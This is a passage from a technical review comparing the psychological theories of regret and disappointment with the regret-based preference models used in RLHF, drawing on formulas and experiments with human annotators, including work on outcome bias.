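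If people feel disappointment, the value of another slider depends on their chance of winning. For a prize of £2 and d − e = 0.5, Bell's formula makes one more slider worth 2.2 pence to someone with a 60% chance and 1.8 pence to someone with a 40% chance. A rival's high score lowers the chance of winning, so it should discourage effort. Gill and Prowse found that it did, and more so when the prize was larger. Their design removes the usual strategic reason for reacting to a rival, but it doesn't rule out other reasons to try less against a strong opponent, such as embarrassment at being far behind.

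### Who caused the outcome

People can choose an option but not the state of the world. If regret comes from comparing options and disappointment from comparing states, people should feel more responsible for what they regret than for what disappoints them. Not everyone agrees that regret involves responsibility. The philosopher Robert Solomon wrote in 1976 that people who feel regret blame circumstances beyond their control. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan reported five experiments in 1997 in which responsibility seemed to make no difference.

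Their participants read about students who ended up in a particular class, either by choosing it or because a computer assigned them to it. Participants judged the students equally happy in both cases. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, suspected that happiness was too general a measure. They repeated the design with 60 Dutch students and then with 80, and asked about regret and disappointment separately. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 9, for a student called Alan who moved from an excellent class to a mediocre one:

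| | Alan's own choice | Computer's assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, first experiment | 7.23 | 3.53 |
| Regret, second experiment | 7.70 | 2.95 |
| Disappointment, first experiment | 6.10 | 7.43 |
| Disappointment, second experiment | 6.15 | 7.30 |

Responsibility more than doubled regret and somewhat reduced disappointment. Happiness ratings again did not differ significantly. In the first experiment, Alan's happiness was closely related to his disappointment (a partial correlation of −0.62) but hardly at all to his regret (−0.04). Asking how satisfied someone is with an outcome could therefore reveal almost nothing about their regret.

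The economic theories explain only part of this. Alan loses the same excellent class in both cases, so their formulas don't make the computer's assignment more disappointing. The participants were also judging a fictional student, and the results might reflect how people use the words "regret" and "disappointment". Zeelenberg and colleagues reply that the emotions feel different. When other participants recalled events from their own lives, those who described regret reported a stronger urge to kick themselves (7.1 against 5.2 out of 9), while those who described disappointment felt more powerless (7.1 against 5.8). This supports their reply, but these participants were also responding to the words, so behaviour is better evidence. The 2000 review describes a study of dissatisfied customers in which regret led people to switch providers, while disappointment led them to complain and to tell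 others.

Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998), in *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions*, tested whether regret and disappointment involve different comparisons. They asked 130 students to recall an event that had caused intense regret or intense disappointment, and then to complete sentences beginning "If only". In the regret group, 68% first imagined acting differently, compared with 40% in the disappointment group. The two groups rated their events as equally bad, so the severity of the events can't explain the difference.

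In a second study, 50 students imagined missing a bus for a day trip after a late night, a puncture and a blocked tram. Half then thought of ways they could have acted differently, and the other half thought of ways the circumstances could have been different. The first group reported more regret than disappointment, and the second group reported the reverse. Everyone had read the same story, so the difference must have come from the alternatives they imagined. A third study with 140 people and another story gave similar results. These results are good evidence for the central distinction between the two theories, and they don't depend on the exact shape of any formula.

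### Feelings and choices

In *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014), Robb Rutledge and colleagues studied how feelings change from moment to moment. In the laboratory, 26 people chose repeatedly between guaranteed sums and gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Every few choices, they rated how happy they were. Another 18,420 people played a similar game on their phones.

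The model explains happiness by recent certain payments, the average payoffs of recently chosen gambles, and prediction errors, with older events counting for less. A prediction error is an outcome minus the gamble's average payoff, which is also the gap in Bell's theory. If w₁ is the weight of the average payoff and w₂ the weight of the prediction error, a single gamble contributes

w₁ × average + w₂ × (outcome − average) = w₂ × outcome − (w₂ − w₁) × average

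The researchers found that w₂ was larger than w₁, so for the same outcome, people were less happy if they had expected more. A high expectation still raised happiness before they knew the result. Total earnings in the game did not explain how happy people were.

The experiment supports the idea that how people feel about an outcome depends on what they expected. It provides less evidence about whether that expectation is the average or Gul's certainty equivalent, since the researchers did not set out to compare the two. It also measured what people felt after choosing, while disappointment theory further claims that people foresee disappointment and choose so as to avoid it. That claim has much weaker support. Disappointment theory can explain the choices people make in Allais's problem, but so can prospect theory. Gill and Prowse's contest is probably the best evidence that anticipated disappointment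 changes behaviour, but it concerns effort rather than choices between gambles.

People can also protect themselves from disappointment by expecting less. The 2000 review describes an experiment in which psychology students took a test and estimated their scores, once straight afterwards and again just before learning the results. Students who had been told that the test predicted success as a psychologist lowered their estimates the second time. Those told that it predicted success as a lawyer had less to lose and did not. Bell suggests that people who particularly dislike disappointment may learn to be pessimistic. In the formulas of Bell, Loomes and Sugden, and Gul, the odds and the payoffs determine what a person expects, so none of these formulas covers someone who takes the riskier gamble and keeps their expectations low.

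## Where the definitions agree and where they part

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that wins 11 with a probability of 75% and loses 30 with a probability of 25%. The gamble yields 0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 on average, so it is slightly better. Under advantage regret, gambling has a regret of 0 and taking the certain 0 has a regret of 0.75. An annotator who follows that model has a 68% chance of preferring a segment in which the agent gambles to one in which it takes the certain 0, even if the gamble loses 30.

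Regret theory gives the opposite answer. The gamble beats the certain 0 by 11 when it pays and falls short of it by 30 when it doesn't. With the signed square, the sum for the gamble is

0.75 × 11² − 0.25 × 30² = 90.75 − 225 = −134.25

so the person takes the certain 0. A much gentler curve would do the same. The choice switches once the exponent on the gap passes about 1.1, and Baillon and colleagues measured an average of 1.67 in their students.

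A person who dislikes disappointment also plays safe. The gamble falls below its average only when it loses, and then by 30.75, so the average shortfall is 0.25 × 30.75 = 7.69. If the weight on disappointment exceeds the weight on elation by 0.2, Bell's formula values the gamble at

0.75 − 0.2 × 7.69 = 0.75 − 1.54 = −0.79

which is less than the certain 0. An excess of about 0.1 would be enough. Gul's version has almost the same threshold, since any β above 0.1 makes the gamble worth less than nothing.

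The amounts in this gamble are rewards, not money. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward, so the reward function should already account for each extra dollar mattering less. Someone who refuses the gamble therefore disagrees with the standard that advantage regret applies to the agent.

The two psychological theories can also disagree. The earlier lottery ticket costs 2 for a 1% chance of 100, so buying it has an advantage regret of 1. Under Bell's disappointment formula, with the same weights as before, the ticket is worth −1.2 and a person refuses it, but under regret theory with the signed square, a person buys it. Caution alone is therefore poor evidence that someone is avoiding regret.

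### Five points of comparison

| | Advantage regret | Regret theory | Disappointment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the option compared with? | The average return of the best action | What the other option yields in the same state of the world | What the same option led the person to expect |
| Does luck count? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do large gaps weigh more than in proportion? | No | Yes, with regret aversion | It depends on the version |
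| Can choices run in a cycle? | No | Yes, unless ψ is a difference of utilities | No |
| Whose decision is judged? | The agent's, by an annotator | The chooser's own | None: the person reacts to an outcome, whoever chose the option |

"Luck counts" needs care when applied to annotators. Regret theory and disappointment theory describe choices made before the outcome is known, when the person choosing weighs every possible outcome. An annotator usually sees a segment after its outcome is known. They might imagine being back at the moment of choice, and could then mark the agent down for gambling even in a clip where it wins 11. Or they might react to the ending and prefer the winning clip, which would make the label outcome-based. The psychological theories don't establish which of these an annotator does.

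Regret theory also requires comparing the outcomes of both options in the same state of the world. Random events can differ between two clips from separate simulator runs, so the second clip doesn't show what its action would have yielded under the first clip's conditions.

### The best choice and the best choice in hindsight

Definitions of both kinds of regret can use the word "best", but they average at different points. Laciana and Weber use a version of regret theory that compares each outcome with the best outcome any option would have given in the same state. In the example, the best outcome is 11 if the gamble pays and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 8.25. On average, the gamble falls short of the best outcome by 7.5 and the certain 0 by 8.25.

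The advantage regrets were 0 and 0.75. Each hindsight figure is larger by exactly 7.5, which is what it would be worth to know the result of the gamble before choosing. In general,

average shortfall from the best in hindsight = advantage regret + value of knowing the state in advance

The added amount is the same for every option, so it cancels when someone compares two of them. Hindsight regret and advantage regret therefore give the same ranking of the options if regret is proportional to the gap.

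The two definitions still differ in one way that matters for learning. The proof that advantage regret is identifiable relies on optimal actions having exactly zero regret. Hindsight regret can't be negative either, but an option has zero hindsight regret only if it is best in every state, and neither option here is.

These comparisons are easy to confuse, as an example in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* shows. One decision has the better result but could have turned out badly, while another would have turned out well in every plausible case. The paper argues that people often prefer the second, and gives this as a reason to model preferences by regret.

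But the imagined alternatives here are other ways the same decision could have turned out. Someone who averages over them is estimating the decision's expected return, and someone who dwells on the bad ones is doing something closer to what disappointment theory describes. Neither has to consider what a different decision would have yielded, as people do in Bell's theory of regret.

### The disappointment inside deterministic regret

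Knox and colleagues derive advantage regret by adding a correction for chance to the deterministic form. Reversing their derivation shows what the correction takes out. Subtracting and adding Q*(s,a), the average value of the chosen action, splits the deterministic regret of a step into two parts:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] + [Q*(s,a) − (r + V*(s′))]

The first bracket is the step's advantage regret, which measures the quality of the decision. The second is the amount by which the result fell short of what that action yields on average. This is the gap in Bell's theory of disappointment, with shortfalls and excesses counted equally. The correction for chance therefore removes a linear form of disappointment, along with the matching elation when the result is better than the action's average.

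Knox and colleagues do not mention disappointment. The link to it is an inference from the two sets of formulas and concerns only their form, so it doesn't imply that annotators who follow the deterministic model feel anything.

In the example, the three possible segments divide up like this:

- If the agent gambles and loses, deterministic regret is 0 + 30.75 = 30.75.
- If the agent gambles and wins, it is 0 − 10.25 = −10.25.
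- If the agent plays safe, it is 0.75 + 0 = 0.75.

For the two gambling segments, the whole of the deterministic "regret" is disappointment or elation.

The closest published parallel is *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024), a paper on how agents learn. It treats the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent called nature. The return of a run is then the average return from its starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) and of nature's (luck). The averages can assume any fixed policy, and if that policy is optimal, the equation rearranges into the identity above, summed over a whole run. Pan and Schölkopf wanted to help an agent work out which of its actions had led to a reward, and they don't discuss human feelings either.

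Regret in the psychological sense contains one more piece. Suppose someone chooses A and gets a, when B would have yielded b. Then

b − a = [average of B − average of A] + [average of A − a] + [b − average of B]

When B is the best action, the first bracket is A's advantage regret, the second is the disappointment with A, and the third is the luck B would have had. Deterministic regret includes only the first two because it compares the actual result with the best action's average result. Regret theory applies ψ to the sum of all three.

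The two actions from Zeelenberg and colleagues' review, which both pay $100 on average, show why the third bracket matters. Someone who gets $100 when the other action would have paid $250 has missed out on $150 (0 + 0 + 150), all because the other action would have paid more than its average. Someone who gets $50 when the other action would also have paid $50 has missed out on nothing (0 + 50 − 50), because both payoffs are $50 below average.

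*A Generalized Utility Model of Disappointment and Regret Effects on Post-Choice Valuation* (Inman, Dyer and Jia, 1997) similarly divides people's satisfaction with a choice into the performance they expected, disappointment with the actual performance, and regret, which is the difference between the chosen product's performance and a rejected product's. By these definitions, deterministic regret contains disappointment but not regret.

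*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives an example in which advantage regret disagrees with change in expected return, which is the deterministic form of regret with its sign reversed. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random. One exit has a sheep, and coming out there brings a penalty of 50 and ends the episode. Annotators prefer the clip with the best outcome if they follow change in expected return, but the clip with the best decisions if they follow advantage regret.

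### Large gaps and cycles

Advantage regret adds up losses in proportion to their size, so one loss of 4 is as bad as two losses of 2. Someone who weighed losses by their signed square would count the single loss as twice as bad, 16 against 8. The logistic curve doesn't change this weighting, because it makes an annotator more consistent when the difference in regret is large but doesn't affect which segment has the lower regret.

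Among the disappointment theories, Bell's simplest formula is also proportional on each side of the average, but the versions with a curved D are not.

For regret theory, weighing large gaps out of proportion and having cycles turn out to be nearly the same property. Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, use three equally likely states and three gambles that rotate the same three outcomes among them, like the cycle with payoffs of 0, 10 and 20. Every comparison around the circle then involves the same three gaps, so every comparison has the same total. There are only two possibilities:

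1. The total is not zero. The person then prefers each gamble to the next all the way round, which is a cycle.
2. The total is zero for every set of three outcomes. Then ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) always holds, so ψ is a difference of utilities and the person follows expected utility theory.

In regret theory, people who rank options consistently must choose as expected utility theory predicts. Disappointment theories allow consistent rankings that depart from expected utility, because they give each option a single value that need not be its expected utility.

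One cycle also implies many more. Suppose all three gambles now pay the same amount with a probability of 99%, and the probabilities of the original outcomes are scaled down to total 1%. States in which the options pay the same amount don't affect the choice, so the cycle remains. Bikhchandani and Segal use this to show that similar cycles exist close to every gamble.

They doubt, however, that laboratory cycles are good evidence about large decisions. People may ignore the gaps between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 but care about the gap between 8 and 0, so the large gap seems to count for more than the two small ones together. This argument is much less convincing for 8,000, 4,000 and 0. If they are right, regret theory gets closer to expected utility, and so to advantage regret, as the stakes rise. The available measurements don't clearly support this, since Bleichrodt and colleagues found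 that gaps of several hundred euros still counted more than proportionally.

### Whose decision it is

Regret theory describes someone who will live with the result of their own choice. An annotator did not choose the agent's actions and won't receive its rewards. If regret requires a sense of responsibility, as Zeelenberg and colleagues' experiments suggest, an annotator who watches an agent fail has more reason to feel disappointment than regret. They could regret giving a wrong label, but that depends on how the label later affects the agent and on whether they find out.

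Advantage regret avoids this problem because it requires only a judgment about the agent. But it is unclear which agent the annotator has in mind. In the standard model, annotators imagine optimal behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* suggests that they might instead imagine how the agent seems to behave now, how similar agents have behaved, or the best performance they think such an agent could reach.

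The framework for language models mentioned above changes a different part of the definition. It still starts from the optimal value, but it subtracts the action's value under μ, the policy that produced the text, so regret is V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a). An action's regret therefore includes the effect of mistakes the agent is expected to make later. Suppose an agent in the corridor is four steps from the goal and moves towards it, but will waste two steps later on. If we ignore the framework's penalty for straying from a reference model, Q^μ is −6 and V* is −4, so the move has a regret of 2. Knox and colleagues would give the same move a regret of 0, because it was the right one.

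### When the theories agree

If every option has a single certain outcome, all three theories predict that people choose the option with the highest return, because no outcome can fall short of expectations and ψ is positive for whichever option yields more. If outcomes depend on chance, the theories agree when ψ is linear in reward and when disappointment and elation have equal weight, because each theory then predicts that people choose the option with the highest average return.

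This agreement covers which option a person prefers, but not how reliably they choose it. Putting the signed square into the logistic formula would raise the probability that a guaranteed 2 beats a guaranteed 0 from 88% to 98%. The agreement is also limited to options available to the same person at the same moment. Advantage regret can compare clips that start in different states, and it assigns no regret to an agent that acts optimally in a hopeless position. Regret theory has no obvious way to compare such clips, because the actions in them were never alternatives to each other.

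### Regret without risk

Researchers who study travel and shopping have developed another model of regret, for options that differ in several attributes and involve no chance. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that people compare an option with every rejected option, one attribute at a time. The regret of option i is

Rᵢ = Σ over other options j, Σ over attributes m, of ln(1 + exp(βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ)))

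Here xᵢₘ is how option i scores on attribute m, and βₘ is the importance of that attribute. Suppose βₘ is 1. If the other option is better by 3, the comparison adds 3.05 to the regret, but if it is worse by 3, the comparison still adds 0.05. Being worse on one attribute therefore hurts more than being equally far ahead on another helps. The probability of choosing an option is

P(i) = exp(−Rᵢ) / Σ over all options j of exp(−Rⱼ)

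When there are only two options, the asymmetry disappears. Write z for βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ), the advantage of option j on one attribute. That attribute adds ln(1 + exp(z)) to the regret of i and ln(1 + exp(−z)) to the regret of j. Since 1 + exp(z) = exp(z) × (1 + exp(−z)), the difference is

ln(1 + exp(z)) − ln(1 + exp(−z)) = z

Adding up the attributes gives Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Σ βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ), and so

P(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₘ(xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)))

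This is the ordinary logistic model, with a weighted sum of attributes as the score. Every advantage of one option is a disadvantage of the other, so the two asymmetries cancel. Pairwise comparisons, however many, therefore cannot show whether an annotator minimises this kind of regret or adds up what is good about each option.

The ordinary model and Chorus's formula can predict different choices when an annotator picks from three responses. Suppose the annotator scores the responses on accuracy and clarity, which matter equally. The first scores 1 and 2, the second 2 and 1, and the third 1.5 on both. The ordinary model gives each response a 33% chance of being chosen. Under Chorus's formula, the first two each have a regret of 3.07 and the third has a regret of 2.90, so the third has a 37% chance and the others 31% each. If the annotator chose between any two of these responses, each would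 still have a 50% chance. Psychologists call this preference for the middle option the compromise effect. A developer could look for it by asking annotators to pick the best of three responses.

The exact cancellation depends on the 1 inside the logarithm. Gutiérrez-Vargas, Meulders and Vandebroek (2021), in *randregret*, a guide to software for fitting these models, describe a general version that replaces the 1 with a number γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives Chorus's model, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary model even for larger menus. With γ at 0.5, a gap of 1 between two options counts as 1.31 and a gap of 2 counts as 2.52. The larger gap therefore counts slightly less than twice as much as the smaller one, whereas regret aversion in Loomes and Sugden's theory would make it count more than twice as much.

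Chorus tested the formula on choices of travel routes, travel information, car parks and shopping centres. It fitted three of the four data sets better than the ordinary model, but the differences were very small. In travel-route data held back for testing, it gave the choices people made an average probability of 0.564, compared with 0.558 for the ordinary model. The two models differed more in their estimates of how much each attribute mattered. Floor space for groceries mattered about twice as much, relative to the other attributes, in the regret model. Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice research*, reviewed 43 published comparisons and found that regret models, and hybrids of regret and ordinary models, generally did better.

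The model is badly suited to choices that include a "none of these" option. Adding the same amount to every option's attributes leaves all the regrets unchanged, so three excellent responses can produce as much regret as three terrible ones. An annotator who rejects all three terrible responses is using an absolute standard, which the formula lacks.

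## What annotators' labels show

To test a preference model, researchers need to know which reward function people had in mind when they gave their labels. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward function first. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and introduced them to a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the task. Other moves cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took $1 away.

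People drove the van on practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers removed anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. This left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

The two models often disagree in this task. On ordinary road, a van that drives three cells away from the destination and crosses a coin on the way scores −2, while a van that drives three cells towards the destination scores −3. The partial return model predicts a preference for the first van, even though it now has to drive back, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second.

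### Where a segment leads

Knox and colleagues compared the models by their average loss on labels held back from fitting, where lower is better. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62, and regret 0.57. Partial return therefore typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer a person gave, and regret about 57%. Neither model predicts a single label well, but over 1,812 labels the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance, at least if the labels are roughly independent.

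A more direct check supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, labels still depended on how much each segment had improved or worsened the van's position, with a correlation of about 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is a fairly tough test for the regret model, because Knox and colleagues had designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route.

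The regret model also learned better rewards from the same labels. With about 90 labels or fewer, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually scored a little higher. Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra pairs to help it, in which one segment reached an ending and the other didn't. Without those pairs, partial return learned rewards that made the van drive worse than moving at random.

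The labels show that people judge a segment by where it leads as well as by what happens in it. The task involved no chance, so the labels can't show whether people also discount luck.

### Trying to change how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and others used the same van to see whether they could make people follow a particular model. They tried three methods:

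- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. About 40 people took part in each group.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with worked examples and feedback. Each group had ten people.
- They changed only the question. A control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and nine more answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret.

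They also repeated the training experiment, but people learned the method with the van and then labelled segments from an unfamiliar spaceship game with different rewards. The table shows how often people chose the segment that each model ranks higher.

| Method | Partial return: control group | Partial return: after the change | Regret: control group | Regret: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
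| Number on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups in the table best show what people do unprompted. In all four, regret predicted the labels better than partial return. This repeats Knox and colleagues' result with new participants and, in one case, a new game.

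The changes after training need more careful interpretation because the researchers did not ask the trained groups which path they preferred. They asked which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", so a high percentage shows that people could do the sum, not that they had come to like one kind of path more. People who had learned the regret method did report agreeing with it more often, averaging 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

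Regret training had no effect in the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired, and questionnaire answers support this, since people who had learned the regret method found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to apply it. The control group also followed regret fairly closely already, which left less room for improvement. Limited room for improvement may also explain why the question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.685).

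The groups were small. Each person in the training and question experiments labelled 50 pairs, and the statistical tests count every label as a separate observation, so a few unusual people could produce a significant result. The researchers also removed many participants for failing the comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, and this difference makes the two groups harder to compare.

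Labels that agreed more closely with a preference model did not always produce better rewards. People who had learned partial return followed it well, but the rewards learned from their labels were poor because the random segments they saw included too few of the pairs needed for partial return. Adding 50 artificial labels for such pairs improved the results.

### Which future the annotator has in mind

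If people care where a segment leads, they must have some idea of what happens next. In the regret model, they imagine the best possible continuation in the real environment. Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the annotator's own estimate of what will follow, V, to the partial return. This estimate doesn't have to assume the best continuation or match the real environment. They give the example of someone who cares only about winning at chess and prefers a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. Under partial return, the algorithm has to assign reward to capturing queens. Under bootstrapped return, it can attribute the preference to V, the person's belief about who is likely to win, and assign reward only to winning. They also point out that in Christiano and colleagues' early experiments, the rewards learned from human labels seemed to include rewards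 that people anticipated after the clip.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under three conditions. Some reward function must describe which long-run futures the person prefers. The person must compare two segments by imagining each one continuing under a single policy and a single set of rules for the environment, though the imagined rules can be wrong. The person must also believe that a segment doesn't affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Then some pair of a reward function and a V explains all the person's choices between segments, and the reward function in any such pair correctly describes the futures the person wants.

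That last condition excludes some important cases, such as a robot that might break beyond repair. The theorem also assumes error-free choices between segments of every length. The theorem is a reason to use the model if people think this way, but it doesn't show that they do.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* keeps the advantage but changes the imagined agent. Write π for the policy that the annotator expects the agent to have after training. In the belief-based model, a segment's score B is the sum of A^π(s,a) over its steps, and

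P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(B₁ − B₂)))

where α controls how consistently the annotator picks the higher score. If π is the optimal policy, this is the regret model.

The belief-based model is closely related to bootstrapped return. In a task without chance, the values in the middle of a segment cancel, as they do for deterministic regret:

B = partial return + V^π(end) − V^π(start)

When both segments start in the same place, V^π(start) cancels too, leaving the bootstrapped return with V^π as the annotator's belief. In the van experiments on training and question wording, the two segments in a pair always had the same starting point and nothing depended on chance. So the labels support models that count the end state, but they can't distinguish advantage regret from bootstrapped return with accurate beliefs.

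### What a wrong belief costs

The belief-based model raises the question of what annotators ought to believe about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* defines the ideal belief as one that produces the labels from which the agent would learn best, given a fixed set of segment pairs. It then limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose the annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, and the discount factor is γ. Then

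return with the mistake ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ)

The argument goes like this:

1. The mistake matters only if it makes a worse action look like the best one.
2. A mistake of size δ can do this only if the worse action is within δ of the best. The agent therefore loses at most δ each time it takes that action.
3. In the worst case, the agent is in that state at every step. The discounted losses then add up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ).

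With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore cause a loss of up to 10. If the agent spends only 5% of its discounted time in that state, the limit falls to 0.5. The proof assumes single-step segments, labels without errors, and an agent that can store a separate action for every state and follows every label. It also assumes that the ideal belief accurately describes the trained agent. The argument fails for a neural network, because changing its behaviour in one state can alter its behaviour in others.

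The researchers ran the cliff simulation with every combination of four rates at which the agent acted randomly and four rates that the annotators assumed. The table gives the average return after training for each combination.

| Rate the annotator assumed | Agent's real rate: 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
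| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in every column except the one for a 10% rate. But a belief closer to the truth isn't always better than one further away. When the agent acted at random half the time, annotators who assumed a 10% rate did more harm than those who assumed no random actions. Telling annotators a little about an agent's weaknesses might therefore not help.

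### A video of a crash

In the same paper's driving experiment, people who had watched a video of a car crashing chose the more cautious driving more often than people who had watched it drive well, though neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same time, but one was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

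Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers then removed eight at random to make the three groups equal, which left 138. The two groups that saw a video differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Roughly, if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

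The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The researchers defend this as a way to remove careless responses, but the result may not hold for labels that people were unsure about, which are probably common in practice.

Another explanation is that the video may have only made crashes more vivid, without changing what people expected from this particular car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. Participants who had seen the crashes raised more safety concerns, which makes a change in beliefs the more likely explanation. The belief-based model is about how people expect the car to drive after training, though, and the result doesn't show whether participants were thinking about that or about how the car drives now.

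Even so, the experiment counts against the strict form of the regret model. Both groups saw the same clips of the same roads, and the best possible driving was the same for both. If people had judged the clips only against the best possible driving, the videos should have made no difference.

### Tunnels with random exits

The van experiments described so far don't involve luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* adds it in one experiment, using tunnels with random exits. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the destination is far away and a bad one when it is close.

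A simplified example shows how luck can separate advantage regret from change in expected return. Suppose the van's position is worth 47, and a tunnel leads with equal probability to an exit worth 49 or one worth 35. The tunnel is worth 42 on average, so entering it has an advantage regret of 5. In one clip, the van enters and reaches the better exit, so its expected return rises by 2. In another, the van drives on correctly, with no regret and no change in expected return. An annotator who follows advantage regret has a 99% chance of choosing the van that drives on, while one who follows change in expected return has an 88% chance of choosing the lucky van.

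The researchers again varied the question, with ten people in each group. They asked one group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by advantage regret. Labels did not shift significantly towards that model (p = 0.412), and a smaller share matched it than in the control group (61.2% against 65.9%). They asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments by change in expected return. Labels did not shift significantly towards that model either (p = 0.876), but instead shifted significantly towards advantage regret.

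In the control group, where people said which path they preferred, change in expected return agreed with 67.8% of labels and advantage regret with 65.9%. The difference is about ten labels out of 500, and the paper doesn't report a test of it. The two models also give identical scores to any segment in which the van doesn't enter a tunnel, so most of their agreement with the labels may come from pairs on which they make the same prediction.

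This is the only experiment here that compared the two models using human labels, and it doesn't settle which is right. A version that would distinguish them better would show people two clips of the van entering the same tunnel from the same place but coming out at different exits. The decisions are identical, so advantage regret predicts an even split. If people nearly always chose the clip with the luckier exit, they would be judging outcomes.

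### Good decisions that end badly

Psychological studies outside machine learning suggest that luck does affect people's judgments. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew this figure and were instructed to judge the thinking behind the decision.

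A physician who decided to operate got an average rating of 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Students gave the successful decision a higher rating in 44% of the pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 9%. In the studies that included the question, people said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected the ratings they gave.

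The original sample was tiny, but later studies have replicated the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found outcome bias again in a preregistered experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome of a decision, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the bias in 46 people's judgments of parents, in all four dilemmas.

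These participants rated one decision at a time, while annotators compare two clips side by side, which may help them separate luck from the decision. According to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, the effect is smaller when the same person judges a decision with both a good outcome and a bad one. An annotator who sees one van get lucky and another get unlucky may notice that the decision was the same. But in most pairs the decisions also differ, which makes luck harder to separate out.

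Outcome-based labels aren't always mistakes. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be useful evidence when the judge doesn't know the odds, which is why they told the students what the odds were. An annotator who watches an unfamiliar robot fall over learns something about how risky the movement was, whereas advantage regret assumes that the annotator already knows the risk.

These studies make it doubtful that untrained annotators exclude luck from their judgments as completely as advantage regret requires. The question about decision-making resembles Baron and Hershey's instruction to judge the thinking, but luck still influenced their students' judgments.

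### Whether an onlooker feels regret

None of the studies of annotators described here tests regret theory directly. The closest evidence comes from Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, in which students judged someone else's choice between two options. They rated the chooser's thinking as better when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well. Disappointment can't explain this, because it depends only on the chosen option. Baron and Hershey mention regret theory as a possible explanation, since a judge who knows the result may give too much weight to the difference between the two options in the state that occurred.

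This shows that onlookers compare outcomes across options, but not that they feel anything. A student who thinks "the other choice would have paid more" can rate the chooser lower without feeling any pain.

Annotators have little cause for regret, because they didn't choose the agent's action and are paid either way. Some may still feel that they have a stake in the result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes going against their own judgment to teach it better norms. Such people could regret a bad label because of its effect on the system. Loomes and Sugden's formula, applied to the rewards in two clips, would not describe that regret.

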